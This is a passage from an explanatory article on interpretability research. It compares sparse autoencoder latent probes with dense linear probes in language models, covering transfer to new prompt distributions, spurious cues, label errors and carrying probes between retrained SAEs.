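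The dense probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new set. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, but sparse probes that were almost perfect on familiar prompts still did worse on new ones. The team had expected sparse probes to generalize better, because a probe with only a few latents should be less able to pick up accidental patterns. Finetuning the SAEs on chats closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

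Smith and colleagues note that their comparison favoured the dense probe in one way. While inspecting the SAE's latents, they found that one that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the dense probe could not learn them. The dense probe's score is also so close to perfect that the test can't show where dense probes begin to fail.

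Researchers disagree about how much this counts against SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the post that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that transfer better. The experiment also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that if a dense probe can detect harmful intent and the SAE's latents can't, the SAE has failed to provide a concept that people need. Both can be right, since the result is a good reason to use a dense probe for detecting harmful requests but weaker evidence on whether the latents correspond to features of the model.

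Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which to keep. Kantamneni's pruning is close to this, but it uses o1 instead of a person. The pruning helped only a little.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that recent evaluations mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may underrate SAE probes. The objection is fair for most of Kantamneni's 113 datasets, but the eight shifted tasks and the DeepMind experiment were designed to test distribution shift. SAE probes have so far tended to do worse in stronger comparisons. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and co-authors call their results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

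### Good latents that selection misses

Dense probes don't always transfer well either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests whether probes can detect if a question is answerable, using the chat version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents. The probes were trained on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The new test sets included yes/no questions, equations with an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a famous actor or an invented person.

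At layer 31, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for the dense probe. On the new sets, whether the latents or the dense probe did better depended on the task. Several latents and the dense probe did well on equations. Some latents did reasonably well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on yes/no questions. Combinations of up to five latents were more accurate than the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on the new sets.

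Choosing a latent separately on each dataset always gave one with an accuracy above 80 per cent. At layer 20, however, the good latents for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities were not the ones selected on SQuAD. The SAE therefore had suitable latents for these tasks, but the frozen probes failed because selection on SQuAD had missed them. The SAE may still lack a single general latent for answerability, since a different latent might be best for each dataset.

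Ten dense probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on the new sets varied widely. A difference in transfer score between one sparse probe and one dense probe may therefore be due to chance. Repeating feature selection and training on several samples of the training set would show how much the scores vary. Rewording the prompt template made little difference to either kind of probe.

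### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Dense probes may also fail when B combines concepts in ways that A doesn't. Suppose concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in A. A probe for concept 1 can score well on A by partly tracking concept 2, but it will then fail on B if concept 1 appears there with concept 3 instead.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) created this situation with synthetic activations, which were sums of known directions that outnumbered the dimensions. With up to 500 concepts, dense probes had an accuracy of about 0.83 on new combinations. A classifier reached 0.92 when it used codes found by searching a better dictionary for the best code for each activation. The same method with the true dictionary reached about 0.97 at every size tested. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder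 with the search didn't help, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

A dense probe's success therefore doesn't prove that reading activations linearly is enough, and an SAE can fail even if sparse codes are useful. It is still unclear whether this applies to language models. On eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the search method averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, dense probes 95.6 and a TopK SAE 94.6, but the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text.

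### Finding out why a probe transferred or failed

A frozen probe may predict the label in both prompt sets because they share an incidental cue. In one of Kantamneni's tasks, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation could tell AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. A probe using this latent would transfer to any other collection with the same flaw. Another latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks and 1.00 on a passage-length task, and the researchers conclude that it was responding to length.

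To check for a shared cue, one can train a classifier on the suspected cue alone, such as length or the last token, and see whether it transfers as well as the probe does. A better test is to build a version of B in which the cue is absent or is paired with the opposite label. The DeepMind team's harmless requests that contained harmful text are an example, since a probe that responded only to dangerous words would have flagged them.

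Failure has more possible causes, and each has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The latent doesn't respond to the property in B | Score the latent by itself on B | Low AUC, while other latents or a dense probe trained on B do well |
| Selection on A chose the wrong latents | Choose latents again on B | Different latents do much better |
| The labels are wrong or mean different things | Relabel samples of both sets by one rule | The gap shrinks |
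| The SAE's reconstruction loses information | Train dense probes on activations and on reconstructions | The second does worse on B |
| The property isn't readable from these activations in B | Train a dense probe on B | This probe fails too |

A probe trained on A may score worse on B because of the latents it uses or because of the weights it gives them. To find out which, a researcher can keep the latents chosen on A and refit only their weights on B. In the invented example, the frozen probe scored 0.78 on B and the fresh one scored 0.90. If refitting the weights gives 0.80, most of the gap comes from the choice of latents, but if it gives 0.89, almost all of it comes from the weights.

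It also helps to count the chosen latents that A and B share. Chance overlap is negligible, since two random choices of 16 latents from 131,072 share 0.002 on average. But selection can be unstable even within one set, because several latents may carry much the same information. The right baseline is therefore the overlap between the latents chosen on two random halves of A. If A and B share 3 of 16 latents while the halves share 11, the prompts have changed which latents are useful, but if the halves share only 4, the overlap of 3 is no sign of a shift.

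Even well-known datasets can have serious labelling problems. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard test of grammar, and the majority label differed from the official one for 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority label more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and the dense probe matched it much less often than either. The larger probes had probably learned some of the labelling errors. The majority labels can be wrong too, but a transfer test that relied on the official labels could have counted some of the latent's correct answers as errors.

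To measure the effect of reconstruction error, the DeepMind team compared a dense probe on the activations with one on the SAE's reconstructions. Using the reconstructions lowered the AUC by 0.002 on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, but by 0.048 on the new set. With SAEs finetuned on chats, the drops were 0.002 and 0.039. So an SAE can seem to preserve a property on A but lose part of it on B.

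Both probes learned from A, so another possibility is that B's reconstructions still contain the information, but in a direction that training on A didn't identify. Training a fresh probe on B's reconstructions would distinguish these explanations. If it did as well as a fresh probe trained on B's activations, the information would still be there.

### Carrying a probe to a rerun of the SAE

The same method can test whether a probe's latents recur when the SAE is retrained. After fitting the probe on SAE 1, match each of its latents to a latent in SAE 2, using the weights of the SAEs or their firing on unlabelled text. Then keep the probe's weights and swap in the matched latents:

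$$s'(h) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \frac{z'_{\pi(i)}(h)}{r_i}, \qquad r_i = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[z'^2_{\pi(i)}]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]}}$$

Here π(i) is the latent matched to latent i. Dividing by r_i corrects for a match that fires more strongly or weakly overall. The averages come from unlabelled text in A. No step uses labels from SAE 2's side, so the probe can't adapt to the new dictionary. If some latents have no match above the chosen threshold, one can drop them from the sum and report how much of the probe was lost.

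Scoring every version on both prompt sets separates the effect of the rerun from the effect of the prompts. These AUCs are again invented, and all the fitting uses A:

| Probe | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe on SAE 1 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Carried to the matched latents in SAE 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Matched latents with refitted weights | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| New latents chosen in SAE 2 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
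| Carried to shuffled matches | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The carried probe keeps 81 per cent of the original's above-chance performance on A, so the matched latents contain much of the same information about the property. Refitting their weights improves performance a little. A probe using newly selected latents from SAE 2 performs as well as the original, so the property can be read equally well from the second dictionary, but partly from latents that don't match those in the original probe.

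Refitting a probe on the second SAE tests whether that SAE preserves the information the probe uses, but not whether the matched latents can replace the original ones. Testing that requires carrying over the original probe. Suppose SAE 1 has one latent for legal text, while SAE 2 has separate latents for contracts and court rulings. A refitted probe could combine the two and score as well as the original, even though the legal latent hasn't recurred as a unit.

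Refitted probes can do well even on a very different dictionary. *The Signs Were Always There* builds a dictionary without training an SAE, using the language model's unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into next-token scores. Probes on this dictionary kept 92 to 100 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of probes on a trained SAE, so equal probe scores for two seeds are no evidence that their latents match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a useful baseline, a probe on 20 randomly chosen active latents. A refitted probe that barely beats this baseline doesn't depend much on which latents it uses.

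No published study appears to have transferred a text probe between SAE reruns in this way. The closest are Li's removal tests on vision models, which suggest that many matches would be imperfect substitutes. Imperfect matches may affect a probe less, because it only has to rank examples correctly and errors in individual latents can partly cancel out.

If matching single latents works badly, matching each latent to a small group might work better. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tries to transfer attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another, between SAEs with different seeds. When each latent could correspond to a sparse combination of latents in the other SAE, the reconstructed graph scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. Li found that combinations fixed few of his failed matches, so the benefit may depend on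 the model or the task. Anyone transferring a probe this way would have to fit the combinations on unlabelled text, because fitting them to the labels would amount to refitting the probe.
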